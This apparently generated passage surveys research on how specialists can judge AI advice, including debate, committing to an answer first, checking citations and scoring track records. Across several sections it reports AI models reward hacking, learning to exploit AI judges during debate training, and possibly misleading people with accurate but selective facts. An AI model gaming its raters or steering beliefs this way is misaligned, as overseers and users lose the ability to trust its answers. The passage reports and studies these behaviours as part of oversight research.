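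Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They would have scored 75% by copying the AI every time. Reading both sides helped them when the AI was wrong, but it seems mainly to have made them harder to convince in general. On average, their odds on the AI's answer tripled during the conversation, while the other group's rose fivefold, and the researchers found no clear sign that this extra caution was greater when the AI was wrong. Their Brier scores were also slightly worse than the other group's.

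Debate also helps less when the debaters know nothing that the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which short debates didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. They also cite a 2024 study of AI judges by Kenton and colleagues, in which debate didn't consistently beat answering directly unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate helped AI judges only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A specialist may already know most of what an AI can tell her about her own field, so debate might help her less than it helps laypeople. But it might help her more, because she can follow the technical points.

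The truth may be harder to explain than the falsehood. A misleading claim such as "Patients who took this drug lived longer" takes one short sentence. Showing that they lived longer only because doctors gave the drug mainly to healthier patients might take several pages of statistics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave an AI the correct solution to a problem and trained it to convince an AI judge that the solution was correct. The AI learned this slowly. Pointing out an opponent's mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots seemed much easier to learn. The researchers expect sound reasoning to be even harder to recognise in subjects where nobody can prove the answer.

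If both sides of a debate are equally persuasive, the judge may be no closer to an answer, or may decide on something irrelevant. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro et al., 2025) found that when debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage. It also found, encouragingly, that models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, but in direct comparisons their arguments against their own beliefs were rated clearer and more relevant. A judge who rewarded clarity would therefore have favoured the side the AI thought was wrong.

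In the debate experiments, one of the two answers is always correct, but when a scientist chooses between two theories of a disease, both may be wrong. None of these experiments tested specialists on disputed claims in their own fields.

### Recording an answer before seeing the AI's

An expert who sees the AI's answer first may have trouble working out what she would have thought without it. Some researchers therefore recommend that she commit herself beforehand:

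1. She studies the case and writes down her answer and how confident she is.
2. The AI analyses the same case without seeing her answer.
3. She compares the two and looks for the reason for any disagreement.
4. She writes down her final answer, so that she can later count how often changing her mind helped.

The first two steps keep the expert's opinion separate from the AI's so that she can combine them properly. Suppose a radiologist gives a lump a 70% chance of being harmless, and the AI says it is cancer. If the AI says "cancer" four times as often for cancers as for harmless lumps, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers, her odds that the lump is harmless should fall from 2.33 to 0.58, a probability of 37%. If the AI's answer had already influenced her 70%, she would be counting it twice.

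Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which interrupt a person's tendency to accept advice automatically. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that such methods have reduced over-reliance more consistently than explanations have, at least in decisions where the AI gives its advice once. But it cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three such methods failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. The methods did worst among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard.

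Committing to an answer first doesn't make people immune to wrong advice. The dermatology physicians all recorded their own answers first but still abandoned right answers in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong. The laypeople in the COVID-19 study also answered first, and the single adviser still talked them out of many right answers.

The best evidence on the method's drawbacks for experts comes from a trial with 70 American physicians, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). Some physicians saw GPT-4's analysis of each case before giving their own. Others first answered using conventional resources such as reference works, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

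| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) than those who answered first. Answering first may therefore have led physicians to reject useful advice. It also took about a minute longer per case.

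The researchers hadn't planted any errors and their AI was usually right, so the trial was bound to favour whichever order made physicians follow the AI more. The trial doesn't show which order would better protect them from a wrong answer. Among the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

The AI's answers weren't independent of the physicians' either. Physicians who answered first pasted their diagnoses into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case separately. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The AI seems to have been copying the physicians, who could have mistaken this for confirmation. To get an independent second opinion, an expert has to avoid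 seeing the AI's answer and keep her own hidden from it.

In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), some trainee general practitioners in Germany described forming their own view of a case and then using a language model to check it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," though the interviews don't show whether the trainee actually resisted persuasion.

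Other prompts may take less effort than making people answer first, but only some kinds may help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts for people who were using AI to write, and counted both the errors they missed and the good work they doubted. People judged the AI's work most accurately when prompted to examine its assumptions. Those given "what if" questions did worse than those given no prompt. An expert could easily adopt a method like the "what if" questions and feel more careful while judging less accurately.

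### Checking that a source supports the claim

Citations can make wrong answers more convincing, as they did for the dermatology physicians, but the evidence from other users is more favourable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources, even without explaining how they supported its answers. People may have treated the list as a reminder to check, whereas the physicians saw passages that looked like proof.

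A proper check has to go further than confirming that the source exists and is about the right subject. Suppose an AI tells a toxicologist that a compound is safe for the liver and cites a study. She would need to ask:

- Does the study say what the AI claims, or only something similar?
- Did it test the same compound, at a comparable dose and for long enough?
- Could its design have detected liver damage, or did it involve too few animals?
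- Do the other citations add anything, or do they all go back to the same data?
- What has the AI left out?

The last question is the hardest, because the answer isn't in the cited sources. If the adviser cites eight real studies and misses a ninth, all eight will pass the first four checks. Somebody has to search for the ninth without starting from the adviser's list, and preferably without knowing the adviser's conclusion.

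Telling people to do their own research isn't enough. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people search online for evidence about GPT-4's long answers, and gave half of them a research plan that GPT-4 had written. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. The plan gave no overall advantage, perhaps because it came from the same model that had made the mistakes.

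Checks are more likely to help if they are easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. An AI that quoted the sentence its claim depended on would make checking easier than one that linked to a forty-page paper.

Another AI could check each claim separately, and some evidence from software security supports this. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked AI models to find security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis program. When the notes falsely said that a safety check was present, the share of real flaws the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. Telling the models to treat the notes as unverified seemed to help at first, but the result didn't hold up on new code. Having the model check each note in a separate step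 and then showing it which notes had failed raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes were false and did no harm when they were true. With a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

The models were also much quicker to question false alarms than false reassurances. If people do the same, a toxicologist will examine evidence that a compound is dangerous but accept evidence that it is safe without checking it. But the experiment tested AI models, and researchers would have to repeat it with specialists to find out whether separate checks help them.

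### Scoring past predictions

An expert who can't judge an argument may still judge the track record of the adviser who made it. For that record to be useful, the adviser has to state a probability for each claim before anyone knows the outcome, and word the claim precisely enough to settle later whether it was true. Someone else should keep the record, because the adviser might leave out failures.

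A toxicologist could compare two AI advisers without reading their arguments if both had predicted the safety of the same 100 compounds, 60 of which turned out to be safe. Say the first adviser writes brilliantly and gives every compound a 90% chance of being safe. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.33. The second writes badly, but its predictions score 0.20. It gives 50 compounds an 80% chance, and 40 of those are safe. It gives the other 50 a 40% chance, and 20 of those are safe. Saying 60% every time would have scored 0.24, so the toxicologist would learn something from the second adviser and be worse off for trusting the first.

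A short track record can't reliably show which of two good advisers is more accurate. In 50 predictions, an AI that is right 98% of the time will make about one mistake, and one that is right 94% of the time will make about three. That difference could easily be luck, but over 10,000 patients the second AI would make about 400 more mistakes. The track record also has to cover questions similar to the one being judged, since accuracy on common liver drugs is weak evidence of accuracy on a new class of compound.

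Track records are least useful where outcomes take years, or where there are no outcomes to score, as in moral philosophy. By the time a ten-year trial shows whether an AI was right about a drug, the developer will have replaced the model many times, and the new one may have different weaknesses. Scoring only short-term predictions doesn't solve this, because an AI can be good at those and poor at long-term ones.

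Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), which is about using AI to improve how people form beliefs, suggests a way to score a model's predictions without waiting for the outcomes. A developer could train a capable model only on old data and ask it to predict what happened next. For example, a model trained on nothing written after 2010 could estimate which drugs then in early trials would eventually work, and researchers could score its estimates right away. They would have to make sure that its training data contained no later information. Forethought also proposes using AI to write and settle large numbers of forecasting questions, which would make track records longer. Neither proposal shows that experts would use the scores.

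Experts may need help to use these methods. Laypeople in the experiments by Jones and colleagues learned to distrust a bad AI only when the researchers told them the right answers. In the closest test on experts, physicians saw both ChatGPT's benchmark scores and traffic-light ratings, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the scores.

### Changing how the AI answers

Developers could make answers shorter. The contests with champion debaters and the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues both suggest that this would reduce the AI's influence, but neither shows that it would do so more for false claims than for true ones. Shorter answers may even leave out what an expert needs to find a mistake. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw part of an AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least likely when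 they saw the whole solution.

An AI can help experts avoid mistakes by stating its uncertainty, if it expresses doubt mainly about its wrong answers. Suppose it gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and says "I'm not sure" about 20. If those 20 include 8 of the wrong answers, an expert who rejects all 20 avoids 8 mistakes and loses 12 right answers. If the AI expresses doubt at random, the expert avoids only about 2 mistakes and loses about 18 right answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were less likely to follow wrong answers when the AI expressed uncertainty, though the effect depended on the wording. To learn whether this helps experts, researchers would also have to count the right answers that experts reject.

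A deeper change would be to train AI to be correct rather than to win approval. Developers can do this where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. Elsewhere, they might use debate to get more accurate ratings. The AI being trained gives an answer, a second AI criticises it, and the judge rates the answer after reading the criticism. Kenton and colleagues tried a version of this with an AI judge and found that it reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high ratings without doing the task properly. Carro and colleagues cite a similar experiment, also from 2026, in which training through debate made answers to mathematics problems more accurate but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

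These experiments measured how AI models behave, so they can't show whether experts would be better at judging what the trained models write. A more accurate model wouldn't necessarily improve an expert's own judgment. She might be right more often only because she follows the AI, and be no better at catching its mistakes.

### Untested proposals

Forethought suggests measuring "asymmetric persuasion", which compares how well an AI persuades people of true things with how well it persuades them of anything. This is close to the likelihood ratio of being convinced. It cites one earlier test in which models seemed significantly better at persuading people of truths. Forethought also wants researchers to find out which kinds of argument tend to lead people to the right answer on questions that are hard to check.

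Another of its proposals could expose an AI that misleads people with accurate facts. Independent evaluators would have people discuss a subject with the AI, then ask them related questions whose answers the evaluators knew. If people answered less accurately than before the conversation, the AI would probably be misleading them, even if every sentence it wrote was true. Evaluators could test toxicologists as easily as the public, provided they could find enough questions that specialists don't already know the answers to. They would also check whether the AI contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences, which would be one sign that it chooses its arguments for their effect.

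In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose requiring AI systems to demonstrate their competence and make claims that others can test and refute. They also call for "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience, and for technical systems that record where information came from.

Provenance records would address the problem of hidden sources, which caused part of the immunologist's loss of accuracy. A useful record would identify the model, who instructed it and for what purpose, and the sources it used. But a record wouldn't help when a colleague passes the argument on in his own words.
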